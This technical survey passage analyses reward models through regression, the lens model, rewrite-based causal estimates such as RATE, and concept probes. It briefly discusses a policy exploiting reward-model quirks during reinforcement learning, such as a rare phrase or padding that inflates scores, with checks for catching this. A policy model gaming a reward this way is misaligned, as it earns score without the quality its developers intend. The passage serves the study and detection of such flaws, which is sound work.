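In their paraphrase test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reworded the prompts but not the responses, and wording accounted for at most 5% of the variance. Rewording the responses could have a larger effect, because the model scores the responses.

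Some of the unexplained part may also be specific to a single training run. In their training experiments, small reward models that differed only in their random seed ordered 15% to 19% of response pairs differently. If the score gaps are roughly normal and each run departs equally from what the runs share, about 11% to 17% of the within-prompt variance is specific to a single run. No attribute of the preference data would explain that part. An analyst who can retrain the model can estimate its size by averaging the scores of several runs and repeating the regression.

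### Whether the residual agrees with human judgement

These tests show where a residual comes from, but not whether the reward model would be better without it. An equation from Egon Brunswik's lens model of human judgement, in which a judge sees an object only through a set of cues, helps with that question. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the equation to 1964 papers by Hursch and colleagues and by Tucker. In a typical application of the lens model, Hammond (1955) compared ten clinical psychologists' estimates of 78 patients' intelligence, based on four factors from the Rorschach inkblot test, with the patients' scores on an IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47.

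The same algebra applies to human raters and a reward model that evaluate the same responses. The analyst regresses each set of scores on the same attributes, which divides both into a fitted part and a residual. Least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with every attribute, and therefore with both fitted parts. The correlation between the two evaluators then comes only from fitted part with fitted part and from residual with residual. Adapted from the notation of Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, the equation is

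ρ = G R_h R_r + C √(1 − R_h²) √(1 − R_r²),

where

- ρ is the correlation between the human scores and the reward scores;
- R_h² and R_r² are the shares of variance that the attributes explain in the human scores and the reward scores;
- G is the correlation between the two fitted parts, which is 1 if both evaluators weight the attributes in the same proportions;
- C is the correlation between the two residuals.

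Suppose the human scores and the reward scores have a correlation of 0.6, the fitted parts have a correlation of 0.9, and the attributes explain 73% of the variance in the human scores and 36% in the reward scores. Then R_h is 0.854 and R_r is 0.6, and the attributes carry

0.9 × 0.854 × 0.6 = 0.461

of the agreement. The remaining 0.139 must come from the residuals, so

C = 0.139 / (√0.27 × √0.64) = 0.139 / 0.416 = 0.33.

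The reward model's residual therefore contains information about human judgement that the attributes don't capture. These numbers are invented, and the comparison of a reward model with human raters illustrates the method and is not a published finding. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applies the lens model to language models, but in tasks with a known correct answer, such as judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

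Even when C is positive, most of the residual may not be useful. In the example, the residual makes up 64% of the variance in reward, but its correlation with the human scores is only 0.33 × √0.27 = 0.17. The fitted part alone has a correlation of 0.9 × 0.854 = 0.77 with the human scores, higher than the full reward score's 0.6. The best linear prediction of the human scores from the two parts gives the residual about a sixth of the fitted part's weight and has a correlation of 0.79 with those scores.

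In psychology, Kaufmann and Wittmann's meta-analysis found that linear models of people's judgements were on average more accurate than the people themselves. Part of that gain comes from removing human inconsistency, whereas a similar gain with a reward model would come from removing repeatable influences that the raters do not share.

For human judges, C is usually close to zero. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, cite an average of 0.08. A higher value would not be surprising for a reward model and human raters, because both read the full text, which contains much more information than the attribute labels.

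Errors in the labels can also make C positive. If both evaluators scored true correctness exactly and the labels contained random errors, their residuals would be identical apart from scale, and C would be 1 even though no attribute was missing. The evaluators may also share a weakness, such as scoring flattering responses too highly, which would raise C without making the residual desirable. Random error in the human scores and prompt offsets in the reward scores both push C towards zero. A clearly negative C is more worrying because, once the attributes are fixed, the model tends to give higher scores to responses that the raters score lower.

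The sign of C can change from one kind of text to another. Laubrock trained language models on 2,000 correctly labelled examples to tell human-written news from AI-written news. Their accuracy improved on newspaper texts but fell below chance on chat messages, because the features that separated human from AI writing in news led to wrong answers in chats. A reward model's residual could likewise track quality in one dataset and mislead in another, so C needs estimating separately for each type of prompt that matters.

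### What low and high explained variance allow an analyst to conclude

A low R² means that these labels, combined in this way, leave most of the variation in score unexplained. Predictions for single responses will then be poor: at an R² of 0.36, the typical residual is 0.8 standard deviations of the reward scores. The weights can still describe average associations accurately, and the reward model may even be a better judge than the labels suggest, for instance if it detects factual errors that the raters missed. To call the residual a hidden preference, someone must name a property that predicts the scores of new responses and still does so after corrections for label error, curvature and offsets.

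A high R² on held-out prompts lets an analyst predict how the reward model will score similar responses. It also limits how much any unnamed attribute can matter on average in that sample, but it sets no useful limit on rare cases. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a phrase that adds five standard deviations to its score. The phrase accounts for only about 2.5% of the variance, so a regression with an R² of 0.95 could miss it. Reinforcement learning could then make the phrase common. To catch this, a developer can repeat the regression on the policy's responses during training and inspect the largest residuals each time.

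## When a weight reflects a cause: correlated attributes and rewritten responses

A developer who reads a weight of 0.267 on verbosity usually wants to know how the score would change if a response became wordier but otherwise stayed the same. That change in score is the causal effect of verbosity on the reward. A fitted weight equals the causal effect only if the regression has the right form, the labels are accurate, and the regression includes every attribute that affects the reward and correlates with verbosity. Rewriting a response to be wordier and scoring it again measures the effect more directly, but only if the rewrite changes nothing else.

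### Leaving out a correlated attribute

In the running example, the weights are 0.467 for helpfulness and 0.267 for verbosity, and the two attributes have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the analyst has no helpfulness labels and regresses the reward on verbosity alone. The weight of verbosity rises to 0.5. The omitted-variable formula gives the size of the error:

fitted weight of verbosity = β_V + β_H × d

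0.267 + 0.467 × 0.5 = 0.5,

where d is the slope from regressing the omitted attribute, helpfulness, on verbosity. The extra 0.233 is reward for helpfulness. It appears under verbosity because wordy responses in this sample tend to be more helpful.

The error is zero if the omitted attribute has no effect on the reward or no correlation with the included one. Otherwise, it can change a weight's sign. If the reward model penalized verbosity with a true weight of −0.1, the regression on verbosity alone would give −0.1 + 0.233 = +0.133. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the error.

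Adding every attribute the analyst can think of reduces the risk of leaving out one that matters, but it makes the weights less certain. Helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 are so strongly correlated that including both makes the standard error of each weight about 2.9 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

### How label errors move weight between attributes

An attribute can be partly missing from a regression that includes it. Suppose the analyst measures verbosity exactly, by counting words, but the helpfulness labels have a reliability of 0.64. Random error multiplies every correlation with helpfulness by √0.64, or 0.8. The correlation between reward and helpfulness falls from 0.6 to 0.48, and the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The equations for the weights become

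β_H + 0.4 β_V = 0.48

0.4 β_H + β_V = 0.5,

which give β_H = 0.333 and β_V = 0.367. Verbosity now has the larger weight, although the reward model and the responses are the same as before.

| Reliability of the helpfulness labels | Weight of helpfulness | Weight of verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.467 | 0.267 |
| 0.73 | 0.366 | 0.344 |
| 0.64 | 0.333 | 0.367 |
| 0.48 | 0.276 | 0.405 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

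With a reliability of 0, the labels are pure noise, and the result is the same as leaving helpfulness out. Wordiness has the larger weight when reliability is below about 0.69, and helpfulness has the larger weight above that. The estimated reliability of the helpfulness labels in HelpSteer2 is 0.48 for one rater and 0.73 for the mean of three. An analyst with one rater per response could therefore conclude that this model's scores depend more on wordiness than on helpfulness, while an analyst with three could conclude the opposite.

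*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the same error with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and neither affects the other. Over 120 simulated days, their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the link was statistically significant 92% of the time after controlling for heat ratings.

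Larger samples make such false findings more common, because even a small error in a weight becomes statistically significant. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, an irrelevant variable and the outcome each have a correlation of 0.2 with the real cause. With 30,000 observations, the irrelevant variable appears to matter 25% of the time when reliability is 0.8 and 76% of the time when it is 0.4, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. Regressions on reward scores often use samples of this size or larger, so a small standard error does not show that a reward model responds to an attribute.

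Westfall and Yarkoni also report that false findings are most frequent at moderate reliability, which would mean that slightly better labels could produce more of them. A later paper, *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, attributes this pattern to an artefact. Its derivation allows the two variables to have different reliabilities, whereas Westfall and Yarkoni set them equal for simplicity. In the running example, where only the helpfulness labels contain errors, better labels always bring the weight of verbosity closer to 0.267.

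Correcting for label error restores the original weights if the analyst knows how reliable the labels are. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the underlying attributes and the errors in their labels together. Neither method can account for an attribute that nobody labelled.

### Rewriting twice: the RATE method

A reward model can score any text, so an analyst can have a language model rewrite a response to change one attribute, then take the difference between the new and original scores. The other attributes need no labels because they are supposed to stay the same.

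When a language model rewrites a response to change one attribute, it can change others as well. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that tests whether starting a film review with a vowel affects its reward score. One review began with "It" and was full of typos. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos. The score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the clean version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives an effect of zero, which is plausible.

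RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, applies this comparison to a whole dataset:

1. The analyst labels each response W = 1 if it has the attribute and W = 0 if it does not.
2. A language model rewrites the response into the opposite state, with an instruction to change nothing else.
3. The language model rewrites the result back into the original state.
4. The reward model scores both rewrites. The analyst subtracts the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
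5. The analyst averages these differences over all responses.

Let Re(y, w) be the rewrite of response y into state w. The difference for a response that starts with the attribute is

δ = r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0)),

and for a response that starts without it,

δ = r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Neither formula uses the original response's score. The average over all responses estimates the average treatment effect, which is the expected change in reward when the attribute goes from absent to present. The averages for the two groups can differ. For example, removing helpfulness from good responses may change the score more than adding it to poor ones.

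#### Why the side effects cancel

Reber and colleagues divide a response's properties into the target attribute W, properties Z that the rewriter never changes, such as the topic, and properties ξ that it may change, such as spelling. Their proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects follow the same distribution whichever way it changes the attribute. The second is that the reward is a sum,

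r = f(W, Z) + g(ξ),

so the value of correct spelling, for example, does not depend on the target attribute. After either rewrite, the expected value of g(ξ) is then the same number, s. The expected difference is

(f(1, Z) + s) − (f(0, Z) + s) = f(1, Z) − f(0, Z),

which is the causal effect. A comparison of the original with a single rewrite would contain the original's g(ξ) on one side and s on the other, and these need not be equal.

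The first assumption fails when changing the attribute also changes something else that the second rewrite reverses. In one of the paper's printed examples, a response lists what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" provide. To make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o changed this to "unable to". ArmoRM's reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 after the second rewrite. RATE would count the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment, although the negative version is also false or irrelevant to the question. Rewriting twice cancels the effect of changes that appear in both rewrites, such as corrected typos, but not the effect of changes that the second rewrite reverses along with the attribute.

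Some attributes cannot change on their own. A response can hardly become more helpful without becoming clearer, more accurate or more complete, so the result of a rewrite depends on what the instruction asks for. Reber and colleagues accept this ambiguity and recommend writing specific instructions and revising them after reading the rewrites. They also avoid datasets where the attribute makes little sense. For instance, rewriting for sentiment turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square".

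#### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested RATE in cases where they could predict the right answer. In the first, they added typos only to film reviews that start with a vowel and scored the reviews with FsfairX, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. They expected the first letter to have no effect on the score. As they added more typos, the naive estimate (the average score of reviews with the attribute minus the average of those without it) and the single-rewrite estimate both became more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

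In the second test, a sentiment classifier replaced the reward model, and the attribute was length. The test used eleven versions of a set of more than 9,000 reviews, with the share of positive reviews that were long rising from 50% to 100%. The naive estimate rose with this share, although the classifier was the same each time. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, while RATE's estimate did not drift. A third test used 5,148 HelpSteer responses to estimate the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's score, an effect that should be positive. The naive estimate increased when the helpful responses were more complex on average, while both rewriting methods gave nearly constant results.

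These tests show that correlations in the sample have little effect on RATE's estimates. They are less informative about side effects that depend on the direction of the rewrite, because a rewriter asked to change a review's first word is unlikely to change what the review says.

#### Results for real reward models

For several highly ranked reward models, the naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues express all these effects in standard deviations.

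Eight randomly chosen examples in the paper show how much the choice of estimate can matter for length. They come from ELI5, a set of answers to questions on Reddit, and ArmoRM supplied the scores. Averaging the printed scores gives these estimates of the effect of a longer answer:

| Estimate | What it compares | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Long originals with short originals | 0.014 |
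| Single rewrite | Each original with its rewrite | 0.019 |
| RATE | Each rewrite with the rewrite of that rewrite | 0.002 |

The longer version scored higher in all eight single-rewrite comparisons but in only five of the eight RATE comparisons. Eight answers are far too few to estimate ArmoRM's length bias, but the calculation shows that a single rewrite is not necessarily better than none.

Reber and colleagues suggest, based on their full results, that the length bias attributed to reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. One model they tested, OffsetBias, was NCSOFT's attempt to fix biases in FsfairX, including its preference for length. RATE's estimates suggest that OffsetBias reduced the length bias less than naive estimates imply, and that it may penalize complexity.

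The conclusion about length has two limits. First, the naive estimate corresponds to a regression on length alone. A regression that also includes accurate labels of helpfulness and correctness might come much closer to RATE's estimate. Second, the result concerns length as GPT-4o adds it. People often write long answers because they have more to say, whereas a language model told to lengthen an answer and change nothing else may pad it. A reward model could give padded answers no extra reward and still give higher scores to longer answers that contain more detail.

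#### Whether people share the preference

People may want an attribute to have a causal effect on the score. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE's double rewrite to create pairs of responses that differ in length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers then compared the majority judgements with the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges.

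Both groups of models often preferred the version with more of the feature. They chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%. People also tended to prefer the structured versions, so the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed in more than half of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, the amount of the feature had an average correlation of 0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

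The 60.1% win rate for longer responses is compatible with a small average effect of length, since 50% would mean no consistent preference. But the win rate doesn't measure the size of the score differences, so large gains in some pairs and small losses in others could also produce it.

### From single comparisons to a sensitivity profile

RATE estimates an average over a dataset. The contrastive explanations of Jiang and colleagues start from a single comparison and ask which changes would reverse it. Their method needs a prompt, a response with a higher reward, a response with a lower reward, and a list of 15 attributes:

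- content: correctness, helpfulness, informativeness, relevance and whether the response avoids answering;
- style: appropriateness (politeness and tone), assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, engagement and verbosity;
- risk: harmlessness, neutrality towards groups of people and sensitivity (whether the response involves private information).

The researchers compiled the list by asking GPT-4o what might explain comparisons in three datasets, merging similar answers, and checking them against attributes from earlier work. The grouping above is only for readability.

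GPT-4o first picks out the words in a response that are relevant to each attribute, then rewrites the response once per attribute, centring the edits on those words. The rewrites make the higher-scoring response worse and the lower-scoring one better, which produces 30 new versions per comparison. A new version is called a counterfactual if it reverses the reward model's preference and a semifactual if it doesn't. On HelpSteer2, the average word-level distance from the original rose from 0.31 to 0.50 when GPT-4o was not told to centre its edits on the words it had picked out.

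Jiang and colleagues describe the reward model as a whole by computing a preference flip rate for each attribute, the share of comparisons that its rewrite reverses. The 15 flip rates form a sensitivity profile. Each dataset has two profiles, one for making the better response worse and one for making the worse response better, because the attributes rank differently in the two cases. The rank correlation between the two profiles ranged from 0.03 to 0.49.

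The researchers applied the method to three small models from the OpenAssistant project, drawing 500 comparisons from each dataset and keeping those where all three models agreed. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, only one model had a profile dominated by harmlessness, avoiding an answer, sensitivity and neutrality, and it was the only one trained on that dataset. Revel and colleagues used regression on what appears to be the same model and found that training on Anthropic's data changed the weight of harmlessness from negative to positive. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence of a causal effect than either result alone.

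A flip rate also depends on the gap between the original scores. A rewrite that lowers the preferred response's score by two points reverses the comparison if the gap was one point, but not if it was three. A reward model can therefore look insensitive to every attribute on a dataset where the gaps are large. Averaging the changes in score would avoid this problem.

The instructions also ask GPT-4o to make the response better or worse both overall and on the named attribute, so a rewrite labelled "clarity" may change correctness too. Jiang and colleagues rewrite only once, so nothing cancels such side effects.

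Their most convincing test uses a much smaller edit, inserting the phrase "the hell" into a response. They noticed that some models gave higher scores to responses with the phrase, and collected 110 pairs of responses with and without it. The version with the phrase scored higher 75% of the time for the OpenAssistant model based on Pythia, and 51% and 56% for the other two. It scored higher 30% of the time for OffsetBias and 15% for a Skywork model, both with 8 billion parameters. Inserting two words changes little else about a response, so these figures are easier to interpret than the flip rates for broad attributes.

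### Testing an explanation in both directions

RewardExplainer, the system from He and colleagues, replaces the fixed list with short descriptions that a language model writes for each pair of responses, such as "restates the original equation before solving it". Each description names a behaviour that might explain why one response has the higher reward. The system tests each description with two rewrites. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. Any change in the right direction counts as a success, however small.

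The researchers use the same tests to train the explainer. They fine-tune a language model on explanations written by GPT-4o. They then sample several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, test them, and train the model to prefer those that passed both tests. For evaluation, each method supplies three explanations for each of 300 new pairs. The table shows how often the explanations passed both tests.

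| Target reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | Best trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (8B) | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3, 1.7B) | 23% | 35% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 19% | 38% | 45% |

The best explainer for FsfairX is a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. It passed both tests 32% of the time before it was trained on test results, so its advantage over GPT-4o comes from that training.

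An explanation can describe a pair correctly and still fail the rewriting tests. In a separate check, an LLM judge saw one explanation and both responses and had to say which response should score higher. It chose correctly 92% of the time with the best explainer's explanations and 75% of the time with GPT-4o's. An explanation can pass this check even if the behaviour it describes only accompanies the higher reward. The rewriting tests also require the score to change when the behaviour changes, and fewer than half of the explanations passed in both directions.

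#### Whether failures belong to the explanation or to the rewrite

A test can fail because the explanation is wrong or because the rewrite did something other than intended. He and colleagues checked their rewrites on 50 response pairs by asking two language models to grade them from 1 to 10. Rewrites from their procedure, which first locates evidence of the behaviour in both responses, averaged 9.2 to 9.6, while those from direct instructions to add or remove the behaviour averaged 8.0 to 9.4. These grades suggest that most rewrites did roughly what the instructions asked, but one of the graders was GPT-5-mini, which had also written the rewrites. High grades also do not rule out small side effects. The test counts any change of the right sign, so a small side effect can decide the outcome when the behaviour itself has little influence.

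The rewriting rules also make some correct explanations hard to confirm. When adding a behaviour, the rewriter must not correct mistakes or add facts, reasoning or examples. A response therefore cannot become more correct or more informative, so the test is unsuitable for attributes like these, which are on Jiang and colleagues' list. The figures of 19% to 23% for contrastive explanations are lower than the 25% that two independent coin tosses would give, which is about what irrelevant explanations would achieve if the edits moved the score up or down at random. The low figures therefore probably reflect, at least in part, a mismatch between broad attributes and small edits. The comparison also tests only three attributes, which GPT-4o selects in advance, while the original method tests all 15.

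A rewrite can also seem to confirm an explanation when the score rose for another reason. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" and the explanation is that the better response "directly answers the question before providing additional context". To make the weaker response do this, the rewriter added a sentence saying that cattle cannot fly, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The original had said that cattle have wings, so the new sentence made the response more correct as well as more direct, and the increase does not show which change the model rewarded.

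Differences between explainers are easier to interpret than their success rates, because all of them are tested with the same rewriter. A bad rewriter would lower GPT-4o's rate as well as the trained explainer's. The trained explainer may still have an advantage, because it was trained on tests of this kind and may have learned to propose behaviours whose rewrites have side effects that raise its success rate. He and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini for rewriting in training and GPT-5-mini in evaluation, but these models are related and may rewrite responses in similar ways.

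An analyst can separate the two kinds of failure with a few additional checks:

- People who do not know the purpose of each rewrite can judge whether it changed the intended attribute. If it did not, the test says nothing about the explanation.
- The rewriter can also paraphrase responses without changing any attribute. The spread of the resulting score changes shows how large a change must be to count as evidence.
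- Several rewriters can attempt the same change. If the effect appears with only one of them, its habits are the likely cause.
- The analyst can label the other attributes before and after the rewrite, then regress the change in score on all the changes in attributes. This would help to separate directness from correctness in the cattle example, provided that the two do not always change together.

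Editing the reward model's hidden state instead of the text removes the need for a rewriter, but the edit may also change other things inside the model.

### What regression and rewriting estimate

A regression describes how scores vary with attributes across a sample of naturally occurring responses, while rewriting estimates how the score changes when someone edits a response. The two methods can give the same weight, but only regression gives an R² and a residual.

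Comparing the regression weight with RATE's estimate requires a common unit. RATE treats attributes as present or absent, so its estimate for length depends on how much longer the rewriter makes a response. If rewriting raises verbosity by half a standard deviation on average and the score by 0.05 standard deviations, the effect is 0.1 standard deviations of score per standard deviation of verbosity, assuming a roughly linear relationship. The fitted weight in the running example is 0.267. A gap of this size would suggest that the regression omits something correlated with verbosity or has noisy labels for another attribute. It could also mean that the rewriter's padding lacks what makes natural long responses score well.

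Causal effects alone do not determine how much of the variance each attribute explains. Suppose that rewriting confirmed both weights in the running example exactly. The explained variance would still consist of three parts:

0.467² + 0.267² + 2 × 0.467 × 0.267 × 0.5 = 0.218 + 0.071 + 0.124 = 0.413.

The 0.124 component exists because helpful responses in this sample tend to be verbose. It would disappear in a sample where helpfulness and verbosity were uncorrelated, even with the same reward model. No experiment on single responses can assign it to one attribute, because it depends on which responses the sample contains.

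Rewriting has a clear advantage over regression for rare attributes. Fewer than 1% of texts in the data that Revel and colleagues used breached someone's privacy, so a regression has few cases to fit, and those may be unusual in other ways. A rewriter can insert a privacy breach into as many ordinary responses as the analyst needs. Regression is better for finding attributes nobody has thought of, because large residuals identify responses whose scores the current list does not explain. RATE tests only attributes that the analyst names, and RewardExplainer tests only those that its explainer proposes.

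In reinforcement learning, the policy changes its responses to gain reward, so the effect of changing an attribute is more relevant than the attribute's association with the score in existing text. But the policy may change its responses in ways that no rewriter tried, and Reber and colleagues caution that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute carries over to a model trained against it. To check, a developer can measure the attribute in the policy's responses before and after a short training run. If rewriting suggests that length barely affects the score but the responses grow much longer, the policy has probably found a way to lengthen them that the rewriter did not use.

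## Concept probes: whether an attribute is present and whether it is used

Regression on attribute labels and rewriting tests need only a reward model's scores. An analyst with the model's weights can also examine the last hidden state, the list of numbers that the reward head turns into the score. An attribute can be readable from this list even if the head does not use it, so detecting the attribute and showing that it affects the score require different tests.

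### Reading an attribute from the hidden state

A concept probe is a small model that predicts an attribute from the hidden state. To train one, the analyst runs the reward model on labelled responses and saves the last hidden state h for each. In a typical model with 8 billion parameters, h has 4,096 numbers. The analyst leaves the reward model unchanged and fits a linear formula,

predicted attribute = u · h + c,

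where u is a list of coefficients, c is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. For a yes-or-no attribute, a logistic function turns the result into a probability. Accuracy on held-out responses measures how well the formula can read the attribute.

Another method builds a concept direction from contrasting examples. The analyst collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, one with more of the attribute (hidden state h⁺) and one with less (h⁻). The direction is the average difference, scaled to length 1:

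v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖average of (h⁺ − h⁻)‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. In an invented case with only three numbers per hidden state, two pairs differ by (1, 0.2, −0.3) and (1, −0.2, 0.3). The average is (1, 0, 0), so the direction is the first axis. Averaging cancels differences that vary from pair to pair but keeps any difference that the pairs share. If the more confident responses are also longer, the "confidence" direction will partly measure length.

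### Splitting the score along concept directions

The reward head is itself a linear formula, r = w · h + b. If the concept directions v₁, v₂ and so on have length 1 and are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), the score splits exactly:

r = Σₖ (h · vₖ)(w · vₖ) + w · (rest of h) + b.

Here h · vₖ is the amount of concept k in the hidden state, and w · vₖ is its weight in the head. In an example with hidden state h = (2, 1, 3), head w = (1, 0.5, 0) and b = 0, concept A lies on the first axis and concept B on the third.

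| Part of the hidden state | Amount | Head's weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A (first axis) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Concept B (third axis) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Remainder (second axis) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 2.5 |

A probe could read concept B perfectly, and B has the largest value of the three, but it contributes nothing to the score.

These contributions are measured relative to a hidden state of zero. Subtracting the average hidden state makes them relative to the average response, as in a regression. Subtracting the average over responses to the same prompt instead also removes the prompt offset. Many models rescale the hidden state just before the head, and the decomposition is exact only for the rescaled state.

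The analyst still has to show that a direction called "correctness" measures correctness, because the split of the score among directions would be just as exact if the directions meant nothing.

#### Directions that overlap

Suppose the analyst replaces B with a concept C whose direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), is not orthogonal to A's. The hidden state's projection onto each of these two directions is 2, and the head's weight along each is 1. Multiplying projection by weight for each concept and adding the results gives 4, although the score is only 2.5, because the sum counts the overlap between A and C twice.

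The analyst can avoid this by finding the amounts of A and C that together reproduce the first two numbers of the hidden state. Both amounts are 1.25, so each concept contributes 1.25 and the total is correct. But A's contribution fell from 2 to 1.25, although neither the model nor the response changed. As in regression, a concept's contribution depends on which other concepts are in the list.

Real directions overlap considerably. The cosine between two directions is 0 if they are orthogonal and 1 if they are identical. *reward-lens* measured the cosines between directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, and found values from 0.53 to 0.92 for a Skywork model and from 0.34 to 0.95 for ArmoRM. The cosine between A and C is 0.6.

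#### Alignment and explained variance

The alignment of a concept with the head is the cosine between v and w. In the example, the alignment is 1/√1.25, or 0.89, for A and 0.45 for the second axis. A concept with higher alignment can still account for less of the variance in score, because alignment ignores how much responses differ along each direction. If their standard deviation is 0.1 on the first axis and 2 on the second, and the two are uncorrelated, the contributions have variances of 0.01 and 1. Concept A then accounts for 1% of the variance in score.

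The amounts of two concepts can also be correlated across responses even when their directions are orthogonal, and the two concepts then share part of the explained variance.

### Probing six attributes in open reward models

The largest set of reward-model probe results discussed here comes from *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They trained linear probes for six attributes on more than 30 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The harmlessness labels came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the labels for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity came from HelpSteer. Each probe was trained on about 10,000 to 15,000 responses and tested on about 1,000. Their benchmark, MRMBench, has an easier version that merges the original ratings into two classes per attribute, such as "succinct" and "verbose", and a harder version with three classes.

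The table gives accuracies on the two-class version for four reward models and a general chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 87.5% | 74.7% | 75.6% | 72.6% | 90.9% | 82.2% |
| GPM (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 90.9% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 69.9% | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 89.0% | 70.8% | 72.7% | 70.1% | 90.8% | 81.9% |
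| RM-Gemma (2B) | 54.5% | 71.7% | 74.5% | 72.5% | 90.9% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.4% | 66.3% | 69.4% | 67.0% | 89.1% | 79.1% |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models do capture preferences in their hidden states, although no model ranks high on every attribute at once.

Much of this accuracy may come from guessing the more common class. In the training data, 87% of responses are labeled "basic" for complexity and 75% "succinct" for verbosity. Eleven models from several developers scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. RM-Gemma and an unrelated 3-billion-parameter model agree to within 0.2 percentage points on all six attributes, as would happen if their probes gave the same answer for nearly every response. The paper reports no majority-class baseline. If RM-Gemma's row is close to that baseline, Skywork's 70.8% for helpfulness is no better than always guessing the more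 common class, and only harmlessness is clearly readable in most of these models.

Harmlessness is also fairly readable in the chat model, at 80.4%. According to the paper's table caption, such baselines were not trained on preference data, but according to the main text, they were. If the caption is right, most of the information the harmlessness probe detects was there before any reward training, so finding it in a reward model is little evidence of what that model rewards.

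#### Distance to a centroid

To find out which attributes a particular score relies on, Huo and colleagues use what they call inference-time probing. They group labelled responses by class and calculate the average hidden state, or centroid, of each group. For a new response, they measure the distance ‖h − c‖ from its hidden state h to each centroid c. They interpret a small distance as a sign that the score relies on the attribute that centroid represents. For example, a prompt asking how to make a pipe bomb produced small distances to the harmlessness centroids.

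The formula does not contain the reward head, so it cannot show what the score relies on. If the head in the earlier example were (0, 0.5, 1) instead of (1, 0.5, 0), B would contribute 3 and A would contribute nothing, but every distance would stay the same. A response about a pipe bomb may be close to the harmlessness centroids only because those centroids come from a dataset full of dangerous requests.

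The distances were useful for another purpose, filtering responses during reinforcement learning. When the researchers discarded responses far from every centroid, the resulting assistant beat the starting model in 62.5% of comparisons, against 57.3% with ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. In a follow-up, two centroids per attribute gave a win rate of 63.5%, and one gave 63.0%. With one centroid, the attribute's labels don't affect the distance, so the gain seems to come mainly from avoiding unusual responses, on which the reward model may be unreliable.

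#### The link to trained assistants

Huo and colleagues also tested whether probe accuracy predicts how well a reward model works in training. They trained ten reward models from two Llama models, using between 50,000 and 400,000 preference labels, and used each to train an assistant. For every attribute, the correlation between probe accuracy on the three-class version and the assistant's win rate on that attribute exceeded 0.8. Probe accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with overall win rates, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench, two benchmarks that test whether reward models pick the better of two responses.

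Probe accuracy may therefore help people choose among similar reward models. But these ten models differ in size and amount of training data, and more of either could improve both the probes and the assistants. The correlation also does not establish that a reward model rewards the attributes that a probe can detect. A probe that separates verbose from succinct responses would be just as accurate whether the model rewarded or penalized verbosity.

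### Control tasks

Probe accuracy can also mislead when the probe learns the task by itself, using information other than the attribute. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. No knowledge of grammar helps with this task. A probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorizing its label. They define

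selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
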